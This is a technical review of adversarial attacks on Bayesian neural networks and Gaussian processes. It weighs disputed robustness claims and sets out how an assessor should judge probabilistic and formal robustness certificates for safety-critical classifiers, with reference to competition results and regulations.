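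Newer attacks control the uncertainty more directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attack that moves any average under the model's predictive distribution towards a value the attacker chooses. This includes the distribution's entropy, a common measure of uncertainty. The attack follows the gradient of the squared distance between the average and its target. This gradient is a product of two averages, so the attack estimates each from separate samples to avoid bias. A second version pushes the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses. Both versions need only samples from the model, so they also work on BNNs with approximate posteriors.

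A 2022 result by Tramèr, cited by Feng and colleagues, also gives a general reason to doubt easy detectors, because it shows that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a detector accepts a natural input x, and every input within distance r of x is either classified correctly or rejected. Given an altered input within r/2 of x, we could search everything within r/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts. The search can succeed because x is in that region, and any accepted input it finds is within r of x, so it is classified correctly. This gives a classifier that is robust to changes of r/2, although the search might take far too long to run.

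### Why averaging might cancel attacks

The other idea is to average over the posterior, without rejecting anything. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* that this removes the gradient an attacker would follow.

They assume that natural inputs lie on a surface M with fewer dimensions than the input space. If a network has zero loss everywhere on M, its loss can't rise along M, so any gradient must point directly away from the surface. They then show that, for any such gradient v, one sufficiently wide network can fit M perfectly with gradient v and another can fit it equally well with gradient −v. If the posterior gave both networks the same probability, their gradients would cancel.

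The existence of such pairs doesn't prove that they are equally probable. Carbone and colleagues established the pairs in a 2020 conference paper but only conjectured the cancellation. The later paper proves it for a GP whose data lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, so its slope is zero if every kernel value has zero slope. For a kernel that depends on the dot product x · xᵢ through a function g, the slope in a direction v is

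g′(x · xᵢ)(v · xᵢ).

If v is perpendicular to the subspace, v · xᵢ is zero for every training input, so the slope vanishes however little data there is. The same holds for the squared exponential kernel. (The theorem also lists kernels that use other powers of the coordinate differences, but the cancellation generally fails for those.)

Suppose the two-point model's training inputs are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the plane, and M is the horizontal axis. Moving a distance s vertically from M multiplies every kernel value, and therefore the posterior mean, by exp(−s²/2). This factor is always positive, so no vertical move changes the class. Drawn functions lack this protection because their vertical slope at (1, 0) has mean zero but a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who knows which function the system drew can still use its slope.

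### What the argument assumes

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The system averages over the posterior | One drawn network keeps its own gradient |
| The posterior is exact | Opposite gradients may have unequal probabilities |
| The network is infinitely wide and has independent Gaussian priors | The average gradient may be small but not zero |
| Natural inputs lie in a linear subspace | Gradients away from M may not cancel |
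| The loss is zero at every natural input | The attacker can follow a gradient along M |
| The attacker relies on gradients | Other searches may find adversarial examples |

The cancellation depends heavily on M being a linear subspace. If M were the unit circle instead of the horizontal axis, the two training inputs would still lie on it and the model would be identical. But the direction away from M at (1, 0) would be horizontal, and the posterior mean has a slope of 0.28 in that direction. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces when only nearby training inputs affect a prediction, because a small piece of a smooth surface is almost flat.

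Zero loss is also hard to achieve in classification. If M contains both classes with no gap between them, a continuous model can't give probability one to the correct class on both sides of the boundary.

The step from GPs to BNNs also requires assuming that taking a gradient is a bounded operation. Weak convergence doesn't guarantee this, because it allows ever steeper spikes between the chosen inputs.

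Even if all the assumptions hold, a zero gradient doesn't rule out adversarial examples. In the original two-point model, the posterior mean is flat at about x = 1.2, but the class changes when the attacker moves the input below zero.

### The experiments in favour

Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the cancellation on a regression problem whose inputs lie on a line in the plane. Their preprint *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the average gradient away from the line for networks with one hidden layer.

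| Training method | 16 units | 64 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, noise standard deviation 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, noise standard deviation 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, noise standard deviation 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary training | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The BNNs had much smaller gradients than the ordinary networks at every width. From 16 to 512 units, the gradient fell by a factor of 3.5 with ordinary training and by factors of 2.4 to 4.2 with HMC. These figures don't support the paper's claim that ordinary networks approach the limit much more slowly.

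They also attacked image classifiers with 512 hidden units, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The last column gives the share of test images on which PGD failed.

| Dataset and training method | Accuracy | PGD failed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 41.0% |
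| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 63.9% |

In a larger comparison of more than 1,000 BNNs, the more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust to a one-step gradient attack, while ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. A gradient-free attack called ZOO was also less effective against BNNs. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the model's output, so a vanishing gradient would defeat it too, and this result doesn't show that BNNs resist other kinds of attack.

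### The retest

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these claims and found three faults that weakened the attacks.

The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose one attack lowers the correct class's probability to 0.001 in one of three networks and leaves it at 0.99 in the other two, while another lowers it to 0.4 in all three. The first has the higher average loss, 2.31 against 0.92, but leaves the averaged probability at 0.66, and only the second brings it below one half. An attacker who maximises the average loss would therefore choose the attack that fails. Bortolussi and colleagues' own formula for the attack averages gradients this way.

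The networks also produced such large scores before the softmax that many gradients were rounded to zero. Finally, the code applied the softmax twice, which distorts the gradient. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23.

Correcting these faults reduced accuracy under PGD on MNIST from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. These tests allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so they don't directly contradict the table above, which used 0.1. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes on networks they had trained themselves, and found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. With changes of the standard size, HMC networks kept 0.6% accuracy on MNIST and 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for ordinary networks of the same design.

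The 2025 journal article isn't a reply to these results. The journal accepted it in March 2024, and *Attacking Bayes* appeared in April.

### Where the two sides disagree

Feng and colleagues explicitly accept the theory for infinitely wide networks but dispute that the same effect protects the finite networks people train. Their evidence on that point is much stronger. The proof gives no rate at which the gradient vanishes, and an attack that uses only the gradient's sign can succeed even when the gradient is tiny.

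It is harder to tell how well the exact posterior would do. HMC did best in Feng and colleagues' detection tests, which suggests that better inference may help somewhat. But their HMC runs kept only 100 samples after discarding the first 100, for networks with about 100,000 weights, so the samples may have been far from the exact posterior. Even an exact posterior isn't necessarily the most robust one. For a model whose ordinary posterior has an exact formula, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports that a posterior designed to withstand attacks was consistently more robust than the ordinary one.

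The largest difference is between resisting gradient attacks and resisting all attacks. GPs are already at the limit the theory describes for wide networks, yet the gradient attack in Patanè and colleagues' experiments missed adversarial examples that branch and bound found. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments used approximate posteriors and data that may not have met the theorem's conditions.

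Measuring gradients and certified robustness on the same models would settle whether averaging protects a model or only hides its gradient. Researchers could train BNNs of increasing width on a small problem, run HMC until several independent chains agree, and compare the BNNs with the limiting GP and with ordinary networks. For each model, they would record the average gradient, the smallest change that a strong attack needs, and the largest change that a verifier can prove harmless. If averaging protects the model, the largest provably harmless change should grow with width and exceed that of ordinary networks. If averaging only hides the gradient, the gradient should shrink while that change stays about the same size. Repeating the experiment with data on flat and curved surfaces would test the linear assumption separately.

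Some researchers train BNNs to resist attacks instead of relying on the ordinary posterior. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains them on attacked inputs, sometimes mixed equally with clean ones, and its tests include PGD+.

### Certifying a system that can reject

Rejection can still be part of a certificate if the verifier proves how the rejection rule behaves throughout T. For a two-class GP, the verifier must show that no input in T has both a posterior mean with the wrong sign and a variance below the rejection threshold. Branch and bound can do this by marking a box as safe when either the mean has the right sign throughout the box or the variance is above the threshold throughout it.

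In the two-point model with γ = 1.5, the attacker can reach inputs down to −0.5 and change the class. But the variance at every misclassified input in T is at least 0.249, so a system with a threshold of 0.15 rejects all of them. Proving this in a larger model requires the lower bound on the variance, which takes a lot of computation. The certificate guarantees that the system won't accept a changed decision anywhere in T, but the attacker may still be able to make the system reject the input.

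## Judging a certificate for safety-critical use

An assessor approving a classifier for a car or an aircraft may receive a certificate as a single sentence, such as "With probability 0.999, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters this decision." (Here and below, pixel values run from 0 to 1.) Many of the methods above could produce such a certificate. Each term in it depends on unstated assumptions, which the assessor has to identify.

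### What the 0.999 measures

Suppose a manufacturer installs the classifier in 10,000 cars. If each car runs its own network drawn from the posterior, an attacker may be able to fool about ten cars at this image, and the attack will work on those cars every time. If all the cars run the same averaged classifier and the verifier relied on sampling, 0.999 is the confidence level of the sampling result, and the certificate is valid for all the cars or for none. If the 0.999 refers to random noise, the words "no change" in the certificate are wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool every car.

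When a certificate gives the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe at one image, the chances of failure add up across images. If 1,000 images each have a 0.999 certificate, a car running one drawn network could still have, on average, one image at which an attacker can fool it.

If 0.999 is instead read as the probability that the true relationship between images and classes behaves well on T, it is a belief that depends on the kernel and the prior. In the two-point model, a drawn function is negative at x = 0.8 with probability 1.0%. Shortening the kernel's lengthscale from 1 to 0.5 raises this to 3.9%. We can't tell from the data which lengthscale is right, because the likelihood of the two labels is only 1.13 times higher under the shorter one. The averaged decision is the same under both, since both posterior means are positive exactly when x is above zero. A decision certificate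 describes what a program computes, so it stays valid even if the prior is wrong.

More data don't always fix the problem. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which GP confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should. One reason is that the assumed GP may be unable to generate the true function. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a slightly modified squared exponential kernel. They proved that the posterior is overconfident for a large class of true functions when the kernel's scale is chosen by maximising the likelihood, as is common. The proof covers an idealised problem with noise at every input, but they saw the same effect in simulations of regression and classification with small samples. Under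 further conditions, widening the intervals by a logarithmic factor corrects it.

An assessor can test for overconfidence with held-out data. For a regression model, 95% intervals should miss about 50 of 1,000 held-out values, give or take about 7, so 80 misses would be a clear warning. To correct overconfidence, *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from the model's errors on held-out data. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on the prior being right, but it holds only on average over inputs like the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover an input that an attacker has picked.

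### Which posterior the verifier used

The choice of approximation can matter more than the choice of kernel. At the unaltered test point x* = 1, a function drawn from the two-point model is positive with probability 0.9985 under label regression, 0.729 under the exact posterior with a probit link, and 0.715 under the Laplace approximation. A certificate with probability 0.998 could therefore be correct for label regression even though more than a quarter of the functions drawn from the exact posterior are negative at x* before any attack.

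A proof covers only the posterior that the verifier used and can't show how close that posterior is to the exact one. The assessor should ask which approximation the verifier used and compare it with a long sampling run at a few test points.

### Whether T contains real manipulations

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) shows two physically altered traffic signs, one with graffiti and one with a patch of sunlight. Black paint on a white sign changes a pixel by almost 1, far more than the permitted 0.1. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can also change the pixels along a sharp edge by 1. A box of half-width 0.1 around the original image contains none of these altered images.

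Increasing γ until the box contains them doesn't work. At γ = 0.5, the box around every image contains the same uniformly grey image, so a classifier can't have valid certificates for two images that it puts in different classes.

Building T from the manipulation itself is better. Björklund and colleagues let the pixels in a patch take any colour and keep the rest of the image fixed. Their program, PREMAP2, finds sets of patch patterns that provably leave the decision unchanged, and uses sampling to estimate what share of all patterns these sets cover. That share is useful when nobody chooses the pattern, as with sunlight, but not for stickers, because an attacker could choose a pattern outside these sets.

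T can also have the right shape but be too small to matter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that models the movement of an indoor robot's camera. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm in either direction. Covering 1 cm in either direction would take 1,000 boxes of that size, which is feasible for movement along one line. A camera that can move and turn freely has six coordinates, so the same approach would need about 10¹⁸ boxes.

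A direct check is to photograph real manipulations, align the pictures with the originals and measure the largest change in any pixel for each. The certificate doesn't cover a manipulation if this change exceeds γ.

### How many pixels, and how large a network

"Up to 0.1 per pixel" does not specify how many pixels the attacker can change. The image experiments with GPs, for instance, allowed changes to only a few selected pixels. For the earlier linear classifier, which adds up 784 pixel values, changing ten pixels by 0.1 moves the score by at most 1. An attacker who can change every pixel can move the score by 1 with changes of only 0.0013 per pixel, about a third of one grey level.

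The assessor can tell from the specification file which inputs the attacker controls. In the competition's standard format, the file gives a lower and an upper bound for every input, and the attacker controls only those whose bounds differ.

The same question applies to claims about network size. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all of the network's 18 properties, but some of them allowed changes to only one pixel. Other results from the tool show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

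| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign networks with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGGNet16, and no pixel could change by more than 1/255, yet 77 of their 200 properties remained undecided. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could verify, so a tool would do better on ordinary test images. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track.

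No tool in the benchmark proved any property for traffic signs. A supplier who claims to have verified a traffic sign classifier should therefore be able to explain how its network or its choice of T differs from the benchmark's.

### Correct as well as stable

A classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" would pass the sample certificate for every image, at any γ and with probability 1. If 99% of camera frames contain no pedestrian, it is also 99% accurate. An assessor would see the problem only by measuring accuracy separately for each true class, because accuracy is zero for pedestrians.

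The remedy is to ask for certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies. Ladner and colleagues report it for several networks, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 network | Change allowed per pixel value | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
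| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the verifier proved 60.3% of images robust for the wide network and 66.0% for the other, but it timed out on more of the wide network's images. If all the undecided images are robust, the true figures could be as high as 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the other, so the results don't show which is more robust. An assessor comparing suppliers should therefore ask for the undecided share as well.

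For these networks, a change of 8/255 came with a large loss of accuracy, even though it is only about 0.03, less than a third of the 0.1 in the sample certificate. Classifiers of handwritten digits tolerate changes of 0.1 much better than classifiers of colour photographs do. If a supplier claims γ = 0.1 on every pixel of ordinary photographs and reports high certified accuracy, the assessor should recheck the scale of the pixel values and the number of pixels that can change.

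### The deployed program

Most proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of every operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited floating-point rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims. Careful verifiers now allow for rounding in their own calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that this isn't enough, because the deployed network may round differently. They built networks whose behaviour changed with the numerical precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed the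 change in at least one of them.

They designed these networks to mislead, so the result doesn't show how often an honestly trained network would go wrong. But it means an assessor who doesn't trust the supplier can't rely on a proof about the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound proof will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Ideally, the deployed program performs its operations in a fixed order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known bounds.

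Another safeguard is to require a margin larger than the possible rounding error. When a program adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the total rounding error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 784 products with absolute values that sum to 100, the error is at most 0.005. A proof that this sum stays above 0.01 would still hold after rounding, but a proof that it stays above 0.001 might not. In a deep network, the verifier has to carry the error through every later layer. Very large values that almost cancel are a warning sign because they make the error bound large.

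Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Batten and colleagues found a bug that had inflated the probabilities in an earlier BNN study. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample.

The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so a high score doesn't show that a tool's proofs are correct either. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. The extra 77 proofs may be right, but ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search over sampled inputs finds no violation. Its author describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

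An assessor should therefore ask what a positive verdict from the tool means and run a second verifier built on different code. A proof that a small, separate program can check would be best. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually, but don't yet.

### From one image to a failure rate

The sample certificate covers one image, while a safety case needs a failure rate for the whole system in use. A simple upper limit on the share of wrong decisions is

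A + B + C,

where A is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies or the verifier can't certify, B is the share of decisions in which the real change lies outside T, and C is the failure probability that the certificates allow.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images are both correct and certified. With 95% confidence, A is then at most 6.3%. If all 1,000 had passed, the 3/n rule would put that bound at 0.3%. With A at 6.3%, B at 1% and C at 0.1%, the total is 7.4%. Raising the certificate's probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 would lower the total only to 7.3%, while certifying more of the images would lower it much further. B has to be measured in the field, because a proof about T cannot establish how often real inputs leave it.

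The estimate of A also assumes that the test images are independent. If 1,000 frames come from ten drives and conditions hardly change within a drive, they provide little more information than ten independent samples. Ten samples without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%.

An attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose an uncertified one, so an average over images doesn't measure the risk from that attacker. The system could run the verifier on each live input and switch to a backup when the input can't be certified, but the verifier would have to finish before the decision is due. Bounds that hold over the whole input domain make this live check unnecessary, but they cover a narrower range of attacks.

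### A checklist for the assessor

| Question | Warning sign | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| What is random? | The probability has no stated source | The formula, with the random quantity marked |
| Does the probability depend on the prior? | Held-out values fall outside their intervals too often | Results for several plausible kernels |
| Which posterior did the verifier use? | The report names no inference method | A comparison with long sampling runs |
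| Does T match real manipulations? | Real changes exceed γ | A set built from the manipulation |
| How many inputs can change? | Most lower and upper bounds in the specification are equal | The number and choice of free inputs |
| Is the decision correct? | One class has very low accuracy | Certified accuracy for each class, and the undecided share |
| Does the proof cover the deployed program? | The margin is close to zero, or the hardware differs | A rounding bound for the actual software and hardware |
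| Is the verifier right? | Only one tool has produced the result | A second verifier or a checkable proof |
| How does the result apply in operation? | The test images come from a few recordings | An independent sample, and field data on changes outside T |

### What authorities ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples and attacks on training data. None of the certificates here address attacks on training data. Because the article doesn't set a perturbation size, an acceptable failure probability or a method of proof, a certificate can support a claim of robustness but can't establish compliance.

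The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the international standard closest to this subject. It describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, but it doesn't set a required level of robustness. Its companion report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, treats statistical methods as separate from formal ones, so a certificate based on sampling would count as statistical. Both documents are about neural networks, so GP classifiers are outside their stated scope.

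In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify the stability and robustness of the trained model, and then of the version that runs on the aircraft. The second step addresses the gap that Szász and colleagues exposed. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods in a 2023 report, ForMuLA. Collins supplied a VNN-COMP benchmark with three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The properties to verify include robustness, monotonicity, and that the estimate stays within an expected range for given inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, but the networks have at most 262,000 parameters, and the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 inputs change.

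None of these documents sets a probability at which a robustness certificate becomes acceptable, and none rules out probabilistic evidence. Such evidence fits most clearly in aviation, because aircraft safety assessments already use failure rates. EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes requires catastrophic failures to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. At 99.9% robustness, the camera system described earlier would fail about 108 times an hour. Other equipment would have to catch almost all of those failures, but a second network trained on the same data might well fail on the same inputs.
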